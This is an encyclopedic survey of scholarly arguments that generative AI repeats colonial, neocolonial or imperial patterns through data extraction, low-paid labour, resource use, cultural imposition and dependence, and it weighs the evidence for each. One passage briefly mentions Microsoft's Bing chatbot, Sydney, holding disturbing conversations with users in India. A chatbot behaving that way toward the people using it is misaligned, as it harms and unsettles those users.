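# Generative AI as Empire and as Digital Neocolonialism: The Arguments and the Evidence

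## Colonialism, neocolonialism and empire, and how generative AI is made

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in response to a request. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most widely used systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Many scholars and journalists argue that this industry repeats colonial patterns. They say the companies take data, labour and natural resources from the Global South (the poorer and mostly formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), sell finished products back to those countries, and spread the culture of rich countries. Some of these critics call this colonialism, while others call it neocolonialism, coloniality or empire. These terms come from political history and theory, where they have different meanings.

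### Colonialism, neocolonialism, coloniality and empire

Colonialism is the rule of a people and its land by an outside power, which takes away that people's self-determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Colonialism* uses the term for the settlement, violent dispossession and political domination that Europeans carried out from the early sixteenth century onward in the Americas, Australia and parts of Africa and Asia. Scholars do not consistently distinguish colonialism from imperialism. "Colony" comes from the Latin *colonus*, a farmer, and colonialism typically involves settlers who move to the new territory and stay loyal to the old country. "Imperialism" comes from *imperium*, command, and often means domination without much settlement.

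No AI company governs a territory or sends settlers to one, so neocolonialism is a closer comparison than colonialism. The classic account is *Neo-Colonialism, the Last Stage of Imperialism* (1965) by Kwame Nkrumah, the first president of Ghana. It describes states that have every outward sign of sovereignty while outsiders direct their economies and, through them, their policies. In extreme cases foreign troops garrison the country, but the control is more often economic. The state may have to buy the dominant power's manufactured goods and shut out competing ones, or it may rely on that power for part of its budget, for senior civil servants, or for the banking system that controls its foreign exchange. The controlling power need not be the former coloniser. Nkrumah thought that the United States had replaced France in this role in South Vietnam, and that international financial concerns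 with no particular state behind them held it in the Congo. The Congo example lets critics apply his concept to private companies.

Nkrumah did not object to foreign investment in itself. Ghana accepted it on condition that it followed the government's national plan, and he allowed that an investor might earn more on such terms than in a neocolonial state. "The question is one of power," he wrote. To show neocolonialism in his sense, a critic therefore has to show that outsiders steer the government's decisions; a foreign firm's high profits or large market share are not enough. He also thought that even a weak government, if formally independent, might be able to exchange one master for another. He considered neocolonialism worse than colonialism because it gave those who practised it "power without responsibility", whereas a colonial power had at least to justify its conduct to its own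 public. *The mechanisms of neo-colonialism* (Nkrumah, 1965), a chapter of the same book, extended the analysis from economics to politics, religion, ideology and culture.

Coloniality is the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for hierarchies of power, race and knowledge that outlast formal colonial rule. *Colonialismo digital* (García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, 2026) reviews academic writing on digital colonialism, meaning foreign technology companies' control of other countries' digital infrastructure and markets. It uses the philosopher Nelson Maldonado-Torres's definition of coloniality as lasting patterns of power that shape culture, work, relations between people and the production of knowledge. Coloniality in this sense can persist without foreign control. For example, a country can govern itself and set its own economic policy while its universities still rank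 knowledge in European languages above knowledge in other languages. The historians Burbank and Cooper object in *The Persistence of Empires* (2011) that scholars who generalise about coloniality turn the fifteenth to the twentieth centuries into a single European project.

Burbank and Cooper define an empire as a large political unit that is expanding, or has a memory of past expansion, and that maintains distinctions and hierarchy among the peoples it absorbs. Since no ruler could govern distant and different peoples alone, empires depended on intermediaries. A French administrator in rural Africa needed chiefs, guards and translators, all of whom sought some advantage for themselves. The historian Quinn Slobodian gives much the same definition in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung*. He adds that most historians consider empires extinct and think of them as the work of states, although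 in the first phase of European conquest, companies with royal charters often held power locally.

The political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri use the word "empire" differently. Their Empire is a network of power with no central state and no fixed borders, which gradually takes in the whole globe. They contrast it with European imperialism, in which each state extended its sovereignty over territories that could be marked on a map as its own. Critics of AI draw on both senses. The journalist Karen Hao, in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, compares AI companies with the empires of history, while the "AI Empire" of Tacheva and Ramasubramanian (2023) is closer to Hardt and Negri's network.

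### What goes into a generative model

Work on a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts with training data. Developers copy text from web pages, books, computer code and other sources, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and cut the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. During training it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then changes the parameters slightly so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text with tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the program lowers this quantity, the loss:

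loss = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Every token in the collection adds one term to the sum. A language that makes up a thousandth of the tokens therefore contributes about a thousandth of the terms, so the model has little data from which to learn it. Image and video generators are trained differently, but they also learn what is common in their data.

Critics see a first colonial pattern in the collection of material from people who did not agree to it and do not share in the proceeds. The pattern can begin with how officials and companies talk. Hao argued that calling countries of the Global South "data rich" reinforces colonial dynamics, in an interview with the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, before the 2026 India AI Impact Summit.

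A model that has only learned to continue text makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further with the help of data workers, who write sample answers and compare the model's answers to say which is best. Developers then train the model towards the kind of answer the workers preferred, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Other data workers label images, transcribe speech, or read violent and sexual material so that developers can train filters to recognise it. Developers now leave part of the rating to other AI models and hire specialists for difficult subjects, so data work ranges from piecework to well-paid consulting. The colonial comparison concerns the low-paid work. In Marketplace's *Will the future of AI repeat past injustices* (2022), a radio interview with Hao, the presenter described an industry that often runs on low-paid workers in developing countries.

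Training and using generative AI both require compute, the chips and data centres that run the calculations. A large training run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and every later user request takes some more computing. Chips and batteries contain mined minerals, and data centres need land, electricity and often water for cooling. Slobodian mentions the harm to provinces that lose their cobalt and to neighbourhoods beside data centres that run on gas generators. Many of the largest data centres are in the United States, so the colonial form of the complaint depends on the particular mines and sites involved and on who made the decisions about them.

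The last step is selling the product. Most leading companies keep their models on their own servers and charge for access, by subscription or by the amount of text that a customer's software sends and receives. A hospital or ministry abroad that builds a service on such a model depends on a supplier that can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, reduces this dependence, although the user still needs chips to run it.

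In Stanford HAI's *The Movement to Decolonize AI* (2022), Sabelo Mhlambi, then a fellow at Stanford, compares the whole process of making AI with African trade after independence. Multinational companies took raw materials out of the new African states and sold finished goods back to them, so Africans had no part in the stage that produced most of the value. With AI, he argues, the raw material is data, and foreign engineers and investors decide which problems the finished systems will address. This resembles Nkrumah's account, except that he wrote of states that had to take one power's goods and exclude all others. A government that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers, or run an open-weight model, has more choice than those states had, provided it has the money and skilled staff to use it.

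### Five claims

The general charge consists of five claims, all of which appear in the definition of digital colonialism that the communication scholar Toussaint Nothias (2025) gives in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*. He describes a social system in which a few actors with global reach extract profit, data, labour and natural resources, secure dependence on their products, and impose their own cultural norms in the name of progress and benevolent aid. He adds that this system may reproduce, speed up or create violence.

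| Claim | Step at which critics see it | Colonial practice they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take data | Collection of training data | Seizure of land and raw materials |
| Companies exploit labour | Data work | Slavery and cheap colonial labour |
| The industry uses up natural resources | Chips and data centres | Mines and plantations that produced for export |
| Companies impose one culture | Training data and data work, with effects once people use the product | Religious conversion and the "civilising mission" |
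| Countries become dependent | Sale of the product abroad | Captive markets for manufactured goods |

Each claim can be true without the others. A developer could pay for every text in its collection and still run data centres in a region short of water. Another could reduce dependence by releasing an open-weight model, but train it on data copied from people who never agreed. Not every harm in the table is colonial. A data centre that strains the water supply of a wealthy American suburb causes harm with no obvious colonial element. Calling a harm colonial also means making a claim about extractivism, in which resources leave a place while most of the value and the decisions go elsewhere, and about the history of the people who lose by it.

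### How the vocabulary spread

The idea is much older than generative AI. In 1969 the American communication scholar Herbert Schiller argued that poor countries that had to import communication equipment and programming would come under the influence of the powers that supplied them. During the 1970s and 1980s Latin American governments were prominent in calling for a New International Information Order. As Slobodian recounts in The Ideas Letter, they objected that the industrial North controlled the telephone and telegraph wires, submarine cables, news services and televised entertainment, and they wanted governments to act together to protect their autonomy. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo trace the digital version to about 2000, citing Melinda Robins, who asked in a 2002 study of Senegal whether the internet would transform existing inequalities or reproduce them.

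Nothias gives much of the credit for the recent revival to people outside universities, arguing that digital rights activists in the Global South developed and popularised the idea over the decade before his article. Their work and the older debates explain why scholars in communication, law, computer science, anthropology and sociology arrived at similar frameworks at about the same time. His own research dealt with Free Basics, a Facebook programme that gave mobile phone users in poorer countries access to selected online services without data charges. In NYU's *Digital Power Dynamics*, he recalls that The Wall Street Journal found in 2022, from the company's internal documents, that technical faults had left users promised free access paying a total of about $7.8 million a month in the year from July 2020. Nothias takes the episode as a warning about generative AI tools that companies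 now give away.

Academic publications give a different picture of who makes the argument. García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo searched ten databases for "digital colonialism" in English and Spanish and kept 51 studies, all published between 2015 and 2025. Of these, 45 are in English, and researchers based in the Global North led 36. But the review included only peer-reviewed work and scholarly books, not the reports and articles in which activists are more likely to write, so its count is compatible with Nothias's history.

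By early 2022 scholars were applying the argument to AI. Mhlambi and others had drafted the Decolonial AI Manyfesto, a statement on the right of historically marginalised groups to build their own technological futures. He also described Tierra Común, a network that organised meetings in Latin America, and Masakhane, a group that was building language tools by and for Africans. Mhlambi told Stanford HAI that colonisation had been about capitalism, with racism arising later to justify it, and that the same process now reaches people in the United States. Researchers in Quijano's tradition disagree with his account of racism, since they treat racial hierarchy as built into the economic order.

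Hao brought the argument to a wider public in April 2022 with a four-part series on "AI colonialism". Her introduction, MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is creating a new colonial world order* (2022), describes surveillance tools in South Africa that, in Hao's account, entrench racial hierarchies, and data-labelling firms that found cheap workers in Venezuela during an economic collapse. The other two cases are about resistance, by Indonesian ride-hailing drivers who organised against an algorithm's control and by a Māori couple in New Zealand who were regaining control of their community's data to revive its language. Hao wrote that the AI industry does not seize land or keep slaves, and that saying it repeats colonial violence would diminish past traumas. The similarity she saw was a drive for profit that enriches the powerful at the expense of communities that earlier empires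 had already impoverished. The series came out seven months before ChatGPT, and none of its four cases is about a chatbot or an image generator. The labelling and data collection cases apply fairly directly to generative AI, but the surveillance and ride-hailing cases apply much less.

Since then the language has become common. Slobodian counts five recent books with "empire" or "empires" in their titles, including Hao's. Slobodian also notes that a 2018 article on data colonialism, the thesis that capturing human life as data is a new stage of colonial appropriation, has been cited more than 2,000 times. In August 2026 Pope Leo XIV told Catholic legislators that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism", as Gioino (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. Mhlambi had used the same phrase four years earlier.

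## The argument that taking data continues colonialism

The term "data colonialism" began in 2016 as a metaphor. Within three years, two other scholars were using it to make the historical claim that capturing data is itself a new stage of colonialism. Other writers used similar names for different arguments, some about American control of digital infrastructure and some about colonial hierarchies in how companies make AI. Most of this work predates ChatGPT and deals with social media, phone apps and predictive software, and some of its premises apply to generative AI better than others.

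### Data taken under licence

Technology enthusiasts long described the internet as a frontier open to pioneers. In 1993 one of them, Howard Rheingold, wrote approvingly that online communities had "colonized" his life. Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi (2016), in *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, instead describe companies as the colonisers and everyday life as the territory they occupy.

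The theory behind the metaphor comes from the geographer David Harvey. Marx had treated "primitive accumulation", the seizures that separated people from their land and gave capitalism its start, as a finished chapter of history. Harvey argued that it never ended. Owners of capital who run short of profitable investments look for assets they can get for little or nothing, and Harvey called this "accumulation by dispossession". Thatcher and colleagues apply the idea to data in four steps:

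1. A single data point, such as a photograph of someone's lunch, is worth almost nothing. It gains value when software links it to the same person's other data and to data from millions of other people.
2. To make those links, a company needs rights over everybody's data. It gets them through end-user licence agreements, which few people read and which they can refuse only by giving up the service.
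3. Users therefore lose the right to control their data and have no share in the product that the company builds from it.
4. When a company acquires something that was outside the market, at very low cost, and makes it private property for profit, that is accumulation by dispossession.

They conclude that everyday data collection is a form of capitalist dispossession. They use capitalism to explain it, and colonialism as a metaphor to draw attention to the unequal power between users and companies.

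The paper is conceptual, and its numbers describe the size of the market. Acxiom, a company that sells consumer data, had revenues of $1.1 billion in 2011, and one estimate put mobile carriers' data sales at about $24 billion a year. These sums show that data is valuable in bulk, but not whether users made a bad bargain, because people got maps, messaging and restaurant tips in return. Thatcher and colleagues call these benefits "notional advantages" and do not try to measure them.

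The first step fits generative AI well, because a language model needs billions of pages of text but any one person's posts make almost no difference to it. The second step fits only in part. People who use a chatbot accept its terms of service, but developers who copy text from the open web often have no agreement with the people who wrote it. The complaint about taking is arguably stronger in that case, because the writers have not given even formal consent, but a licence agreement cannot explain how the taking works.

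### From metaphor to a new stage of colonialism

Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego wanted more than a metaphor. Couldry and Mejias (2018), in *Data colonialism*, set out a thesis that they expanded into a book, *The Costs of Connection*, the next year. Couldry and Mejias, in *Preface for The Costs of Connection*, insist that there is "nothing metaphorical" about the new colonial era they describe. Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, criticise Thatcher and colleagues on this point, arguing that colonial extraction is a real feature of how capitalism now grows. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

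1. What defines colonialism is its function. It appropriates resources on a huge scale, without legitimate title, and makes the resulting dispossession seem natural. Conquest and settlement were methods, and the methods varied.
2. Companies now appropriate human life, in the form of data, on a scale that bears comparison with the old seizures of land, and they justify it in similar ways.
3. Colonial seizures of land and labour helped to create industrial capitalism. The capture of data is preparing a further stage of capitalism in the same manner.

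They argue that the capture of data is therefore a new stage of colonialism. They define data as information that flows from human life into systems that store and process it for profit. A paper shopping list becomes data in this sense only when someone enters it in a phone app. Text that a company copies from the web to train a model also fits this definition.

Couldry and Mejias rely on historians for the third premise. Sven Beckert, who wrote a global history of cotton, places slavery and colonialism at the core of capitalism's development, and other scholars have traced modern management and accounting to the slave plantation. Economic historians still disagree about how much of Europe's industrial growth colonial profits explain, but the connection is well documented. The second half of the premise is a forecast about a coming stage of capitalism, which Couldry and Mejias describe as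 too new to name reliably.

The second premise depends mostly on parallels. Mussgnug and Leonelli, in *A critical framing of data for development*, a largely favourable review of the book, note that the argument "draws substantially from comparisons and analogies". One parallel links the phrase "raw data" to *terra nullius*, the doctrine that land in the colonies belonged to nobody and was free to take. Couldry and Mejias also compare the terms of service that people accept with a click to the *Requerimiento* of 1513, a Spanish legal text that conquerors read aloud to indigenous people, usually in a language the listeners did not know. It demanded that they submit to the Crown and the Church, and threatened war and enslavement if they refused. The weaker party does not understand either document and cannot negotiate its terms, and both documents make a seizure look like agreement.

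The two documents are similar in form, but the penalties differ, since a person who declines an app's terms only loses access to the app. Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence has a much smaller role today, and they reject any suggestion that data extraction is a new slavery. They also say that power now has two centers, China and the West, and that data colonialism may disrupt people's ways of life less visibly than historic colonialism did. Some critics think the lack of violence rules out the word "colonial". Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial powers came to rely on law and science as well as force.

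That reply works only if the first premise is true. The premise is a definition of colonialism, and the historical parallels cannot settle which definition to use. If colonialism means rule over a people and its land, collecting data is not colonialism, however much is collected. If it means illegitimate appropriation on a vast scale, the conclusion follows almost at once, and the main dispute is whether the appropriation is illegitimate.

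Couldry and Mejias have kept to the same position since. *Today's colonial "data grab" is deepening global inequalities* (2024) presents a "data grab" as the successor to the land grab. Their book *Data Grab*, according to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, divides colonialism into four stages: exploration, exploitation, expansion and extermination. It also says that data colonialism is not a "literal comparison" with the historic kind but a "new colonialism". This is compatible with their earlier phrase "nothing metaphorical", because Couldry and Mejias think that data capture and the Spanish conquest belong to the same category without claiming that they match in detail.

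### American infrastructure and imported systems

The sociologist Michael Kwet (2019) argues in *Digital colonialism* that the United States is reinventing colonialism in the Global South through its companies' control of software, hardware and network connectivity. His later essay of the same name, for the Transnational Institute, defines the term as the use of digital technology for the "political, economic and social domination" of another nation or territory.

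The essay's first premise is that colonial powers owned the ports and railways, extracted labour and raw materials, and had a state with an army behind them. Kwet then matches each element with a modern one. American companies own the cloud servers, the main operating systems and part of the undersea cable network. Ownership lets them charge rent and collect data. The data reinforces their ownership, because a company with more data can build a better AI service, which attracts more users, who supply more data. For the role of the state, Kwet points to the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, which showed American technology companies sharing information with the National Security Agency. Kwet concludes that countries in the Global South are permanently dependent on an American empire.

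Free and open-source software once seemed to offer a way to escape technology companies' control, because anyone could run and change it. Kwet argues that cloud computing removed much of that freedom by moving programs onto the companies' machines. The argument applies directly to most commercial chatbots, but much less to open-weight models, which users can run themselves.

Kwet's main evidence comes from South African schools. A doctoral thesis, also called *Digital Colonialism* (Kwet, 2019), examined Operation Phakisa Education, a programme that President Jacob Zuma launched in October 2015 to bring digital teaching quickly to all public schools. Kwet reports in the essay that Microsoft had contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments and trained teachers to use its products. Microsoft also proposed that the national department collect data "for the lifecycle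 of the user", so collection would have continued into adulthood for people who kept their accounts. Schools matter in this account because poor families often take whatever device they are given. Children then grow up used to one company's software, and some become the country's programmers.

This is a believable route to dependence, and the contracts are concrete evidence for it, though weaker evidence of domination. South African officials planned the programme and provincial departments bought the products, so meeting Nkrumah's test would require showing that Microsoft steered those decisions. Kwet comes closer to showing this by describing how Microsoft tried to keep African governments from using GNU/Linux, a free operating system, in ministries and schools.

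In 2020 the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane published an essay on what she called the "algorithmic colonization of Africa". According to *Transnational AI and Corporate Imperialism* (Arun, 2024), the essay starts from the fact that large Western companies own and control most of Africa's digital infrastructure, and it questions whether Western AI tools suit other places. *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power* (Muldoon and Wu, 2023) adds that, in Birhane's account, imported systems bring Western values with them and hold back local technology. Birhane thus argues that Western companies gain through imported algorithms some of the influence that colonial powers once had through direct rule.

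To support the point about local technology, Birhane reports that Nigeria imports 90% of the software it uses. This is strong evidence of dependence on foreign suppliers, but it does not show whether imports hold back the local industry, since a country with a small software industry would import most of its software even if imports did no harm. The point about values needs evidence about particular systems. Arun, a legal scholar at Yale, gives the hypothetical example of a dataset built around married couples and their children. It would misdescribe societies in which a woman's ties to her birth family matter more, and a model trained on it could repeat the mistake.

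### Colonial hierarchies inside AI

Quijano's concept of coloniality, the hierarchies that outlast colonial rule, allows a more modest argument because it does not require anyone to be a coloniser today. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) argue that colonial rule left lasting inequalities between groups and countries, that AI systems and the institutions around them often reproduce these inequalities, and that any account of AI and power that ignores this history is therefore incomplete. The paper suggests that technology corporations could count as "metropoles", the term for the centre of an empire. This would include Google, whose AI laboratory, DeepMind, employed Mohamed and Isaac; Png was at the University of Oxford. To change how researchers build AI, they proposed, among other things, that engineers examine the assumptions about power in their own technical work.

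The paper sorts the problems into three categories. One is algorithmic oppression, in which automated systems extend one social group's unjust subordination to another. For example, some software for detecting hate speech labels the everyday language of Black and queer people as "toxic". Developers of language models use similar filters on their training data, so this example is more relevant to generative AI than the paper's examples from policing.

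Algorithmic exploitation means that the organisations around these tools take unfair advantage of people, who are often already marginalised. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica developed and tested its tools during elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, and meant to use them later in Britain and the United States. Mohamed and colleagues say that it chose the two countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. They call this "ethics dumping", the export of harmful or unethical practices to places with less protection. A possible parallel in generative AI is Microsoft's trial of its Bing chatbot, Sydney, in India. According to a Business Today report cited by Arun, the company seems to have ignored Indian users' complaints about disturbing conversations until a New York Times columnist described his own.

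Algorithmic dispossession is the use of rules and policies to concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. Mohamed and colleagues take the word "dispossession" from Harvey and from Thatcher and colleagues, but apply it to international rule-making as well as to data. At the 2019 G20 summit, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on the flow of data between countries, because they did not think it reflected their interests. The episode supports the complaint that richer countries write the rules. It also counts against a strong reading of dispossession, since three formerly colonised states were free to refuse.

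These cases come from other people's research and journalism, and their link to colonial history varies. In the Cambridge Analytica case, for instance, a company took advantage of weak laws. Calling this a colonial continuity requires the further claim that colonial rule helps explain why the laws were weak or why the company thought Kenyans and Nigerians suitable subjects. Mohamed and colleagues warn that talk of metropoles and peripheries can reduce people's lives to simple oppositions such as "the West and the rest".

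James Muldoon and Boxi Wu apply Quijano's theory of the "colonial matrix of power" to the production of AI. Quijano described four connected areas of control: the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. Muldoon and Wu concentrate on the economy and knowledge. They argue that colonial rule created a worldwide ranking of places, workers and ways of knowing, and that the production of AI keeps this ranking in place by following it.

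The economic part of the argument is about the supply chain. Minerals for chips and batteries come largely from poorer countries, which bear much of the pollution, while companies in rich countries take most of the profit. Africa, for example, supplies 60% of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics. The labour part draws on Quijano's history of colonial work, in which white people earned wages while others worked as slaves or serfs. Muldoon and Wu see a successor to this division in the AI industry, which keeps its secure, well-paid jobs in Western technology centres and sends the worst data work abroad, for instance to the Kenyans who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI.

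The third part of the argument concerns knowledge. European scholars of the colonial period presented their ways of classifying the world as universal, and Muldoon and Wu think that AI developers do the same when they present a model as general or neutral. Muldoon and Wu point to ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that researchers worldwide have used. About 45% of its images came from the United States, but only about 1% each from China and India. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that its image generator DALL-E 2 tended to overrepresent "Western concepts" and people who pass as white.

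Muldoon and Wu draw on published studies and collect no new data. The studies show that, in many places, the distribution of work and profit in AI resembles the colonial pattern. It is harder to say whether colonialism caused the resemblance, and some of the facts they cite complicate that explanation. They note that much of the refining and assembly of electronics takes place in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea are former Japanese colonies that now have some of the world's most advanced electronics industries, so a colonial past does not determine a country's place in the supply chain. They also mention that Mexico has stopped private companies from mining its lithium, a decision that a government under outside control would have struggled to make.

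### Who colonises whom

These authors often cite one another as allies, but they disagree about who the two sides are.

| Authors | The colonised | The coloniser | What the term means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher and colleagues | Users of everyday apps and devices | Technology companies | A metaphor for dispossession under capitalism |
| Couldry and Mejias | Potentially everyone | Companies, mainly in the West and China | A real and new stage of colonialism |
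| Kwet | The Global South | US companies together with the US state | Real domination of other countries |
| Birhane | African societies | Western technology companies | Colonisation through imported technology |
| Mohamed and colleagues | Marginalised groups in rich and poor countries | Companies, governments and other institutions | Coloniality, which outlasts colonial rule |
| Muldoon and Wu | Workers and communities in the Global South | Western technology companies | Coloniality in production and knowledge |

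Suppose a woman in Ohio tells an American company's chatbot about her divorce, and the company trains its next model on the conversation. Couldry and Mejias would call this data colonialism. The preface to their book gives the equally private example of the Irish novelist Sally Rooney, who relied on an app to remind her to drink water. They argue that extraction can happen wherever there is human life, but that its effects are worst where it meets the legacy of historic colonialism. Kwet's definition would exclude the Ohio case because both the company and the woman are American. For Mohamed and colleagues, the answer may depend on who the woman is, because their examples include Black Americans and the Māori of New Zealand as well as Kenyans and Nigerians.

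The disagreement is easy to miss because the authors sometimes misdescribe each other's work. Thatcher and colleagues discuss services such as Instagram, Foursquare and Google Maps, and say that they write "from a Western perspective", but Muldoon and Wu present them as concerned with free digital infrastructure that the West imposes on poorer countries.

The evidence the argument needs also depends on who is said to be colonised. If it is everyone, critics only have to show that companies take data on a vast scale without meaningful consent. If it is only people in the Global South, critics have to show that they fare worse than people in rich countries, and that colonial history or foreign control is part of the reason.

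The authors also disagree about China. Couldry and Mejias treat it as a second centre of data colonialism. Kwet considers it misleading to describe the United States and China as equal powers, and cites calculations by the economist Sean Starrs that American companies earned 76% of the profits of the world's largest software and IT services firms, while Chinese companies earned 10%. Those figures predate the market for generative AI. Muldoon and Wu point out that China doesn't fit neatly as either coloniser or colonised, because European powers once exploited it and it now pursues its own expansion in Africa.

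Kwet treats both states and companies as colonisers, because his American empire includes intelligence agencies as well as corporations. The short book *Resisting Data Colonialism* (2023) describes colonisers who were once conquistadors and governors and are now the corporations that provide our "basic services for living". Arun finds the data colonialism framework helpful but wants closer attention to companies and the competition that drives them, and prefers the term "corporate imperialism". Her reason is that a company can respond to one country's protections for data workers by hiring in another, and can sell a harmful product elsewhere if one government bans it. She therefore thinks that regulation may need to be coordinated across borders.

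## The argument that AI is an empire

Writers on data colonialism and digital colonialism usually treat a company, a state or both as the coloniser. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's *AI Empire* (*Big Data & Society*, December 2023) instead describes AI as a worldwide network of power that nobody runs. Two later books use "empire" differently. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* applies the word to particular companies, above all OpenAI. Adams's *The New Empire of AI* (2024) uses it for a world order in which a few countries gain from AI and most others fall behind.

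### A network that includes China

Jasmina Tacheva and Srividya Ramasubramanian, both of Syracuse University in the United States, wanted a framework that scholars and activists in separate fields could share. In their view, a study that looks only at race or only at gender misses how different kinds of oppression strengthen one another in AI. They use "AI" to mean the whole life of a system and the mines, cables, workers, laws and ideas behind it.

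No single government or company commands all of that, which is the main reason Tacheva and Ramasubramanian prefer Hardt and Negri's Empire to the older picture of a colonising state. Hardt and Negri also described an economy that puts knowledge, language and emotion at the centre of production, and they saw the computer as the tool through which all activities might pass, but they wrote little about AI. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian argue that AI now does so much to bind the network together that the network deserves its own name, "AI Empire".

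An empire understood as a network can include China, which a theory of Western colonisers would have to leave out. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian list Alibaba and TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, beside the American giants, and add two European firms, Spotify and the email security company Mimecast. They say China's digital economy may look less capitalist but depends just as much on growing markets. They also report that Sama and Majorel, outsourcing firms whose workers helped to train and evaluate ChatGPT, have worked for Meta and TikTok too. This is thin evidence that the American and Chinese industries are "deeply intertwined", because a shared contractor shows mainly that both sides buy labour in the same market.

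### Roots, mechanisms and practices

The framework has three levels. The bottom level consists of four roots: heteropatriarchy, racial capitalism, white supremacy and coloniality. These give rise to five mechanisms, which produce particular practices.

Heteropatriarchy is a social order that treats male authority and heterosexuality as natural. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian start with it because the feminist scholars they follow trace colonialism and capitalism back to it. Their examples include reports from women in AI, especially women of colour, that male colleagues assume they are not technical.

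Tacheva and Ramasubramanian discuss racial capitalism and white supremacy together. They take the idea of racial capitalism from the historian Cedric Robinson, who argued that capitalism grew out of racism and profits by turning regional and cultural differences into racial ones. Their example is the artist Hito Steyerl, who discovered that developers had used her name and face to improve racial classification software, which served to track Uyghurs in China. They present this as a case of generative AI, although such software sorts faces and does not produce images.

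Tacheva and Ramasubramanian pair coloniality with "modernity", the belief that Western knowledge is objective and all other knowledge is merely local. They see the two as the root of mining in Congolese conflict zones, low-paid data work and the dominance of English, as well as the capture of data. When Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2023 that the company's chatbot had picked up Bengali without explicit instruction, commentators were impressed. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian reply that any such diversity is a lucky side effect. They add that ChatGPT and similar tools seem to spread colonial ways of thinking more effectively than colonial language laws did. Their only evidence for this is how fast ChatGPT gained users, which shows its reach but not its effect on how people think.

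The first mechanism is extractivism. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian use "extraction" for the act of taking and "extractivism" for the logic behind it. Their main example is turning human life into data for sale. They also cite McElroy's research on Romania, where Western technology companies absorbed local technical culture and infrastructure, and gentrification then displaced residents. They count even charitable technology projects as extractivist, which makes it hard to name anything a company could do in a poor country that would fall outside their definition.

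Tacheva and Ramasubramanian argue that automation replaces human judgment, as when software decides who is eligible for housing or welfare. During the Industrial Revolution the aim was to automate physical work, and the makers of AI have extended that aim to thinking. They also argue that much of this automation is fake, because hidden workers label the data and check the output. AI could both destroy jobs and depend on hidden ones, but each claim needs its own evidence.

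Essentialism means reducing people to a few fixed, measurable traits so that software can sort them and predict what they will do. This describes much predictive software fairly well. But Tacheva and Ramasubramanian stretch the term to include the myth of the self-made technology founder, which hides the role of family money and of large investors such as Microsoft, with its $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That investment is a good example of concentrated power, but it has little to do with sorting people by their traits.

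The main example of surveillance is the treatment of the Uyghurs. Street cameras record faces, voices, height and skin colour, and the authorities have also collected compulsory DNA samples. Police platforms can link all of this to a person's national identification number to build a single profile. The result is biometric mass profiling, in which the state collects data on a whole community without suspecting any particular member of a crime. The paper also describes a case of refusal. In 2018, researchers on an HIV study commissioned by the Kenyan government tried to take participants' fingerprints. Almost everyone objected, fearing that the data would help to prosecute sex workers, gay and transgender people and drug users.

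The idea of containment comes from the theory of settler colonialism, which holds that settlers who want land more than labour treat the people living on it as surplus, to be confined or removed. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian see a digital version in Nextdoor, an app on which neighbours informally police who belongs in their area, and in internet restrictions during unrest in Kashmir and Iran. The related practice is "technological apartheid", a deep inequality between the people who design technology and the people it is used on.

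The paper's framework fits the technology industry as a whole better than it fits chatbots and image generators. Its subtitle describes it as an account of "generative AI's global order", but none of its examples of surveillance and containment involves a generative model, and a government does not need AI to switch off the internet.

### Why reform must fail

*AI Empire* is a theoretical synthesis. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian collected no data and draw on the work of other scholars, activists and journalists. Their main figure on labour in generative AI, that Kenyan workers earned less than $2 an hour, comes from a report in Time magazine. Some of the work they cite is solid, including well-known studies of bias in facial analysis and criminal risk scores, and it shows that many separate harms exist. They support their new claim, that these harms form one system with common roots, mostly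 by citing other theory.

Their conclusion depends on that claim. If the roots produce the mechanisms, an ethics code or a bias test leaves the cause in place and the harm returns. Reform may even make things worse by making the system look acceptable, which helps it last. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian therefore reject attempts to make AI "fair" or "responsible" and call for collective movements to uproot the system.

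The argument is weakest when it moves from AI's origins to a conclusion about what AI can become. Early factories, which the paper treats as an ancestor of AI, employed small children until laws stopped them. Those laws made the children better off without ending capitalism. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian could answer that employers moved the worst work abroad, as happened in some industries. But that supports laws with wider reach at least as much as it supports giving up on reform.

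Their own example of resistance is hard to reconcile with the conclusion. In May 2023, 184 African content moderators who worked on Facebook and TikTok material voted in Nairobi to form a union, and some of ChatGPT's data workers said they would join. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian describe this as a refusal to take part on the industry's terms. But unions normally bargain for better pay and conditions within an industry, which most people would call reform.

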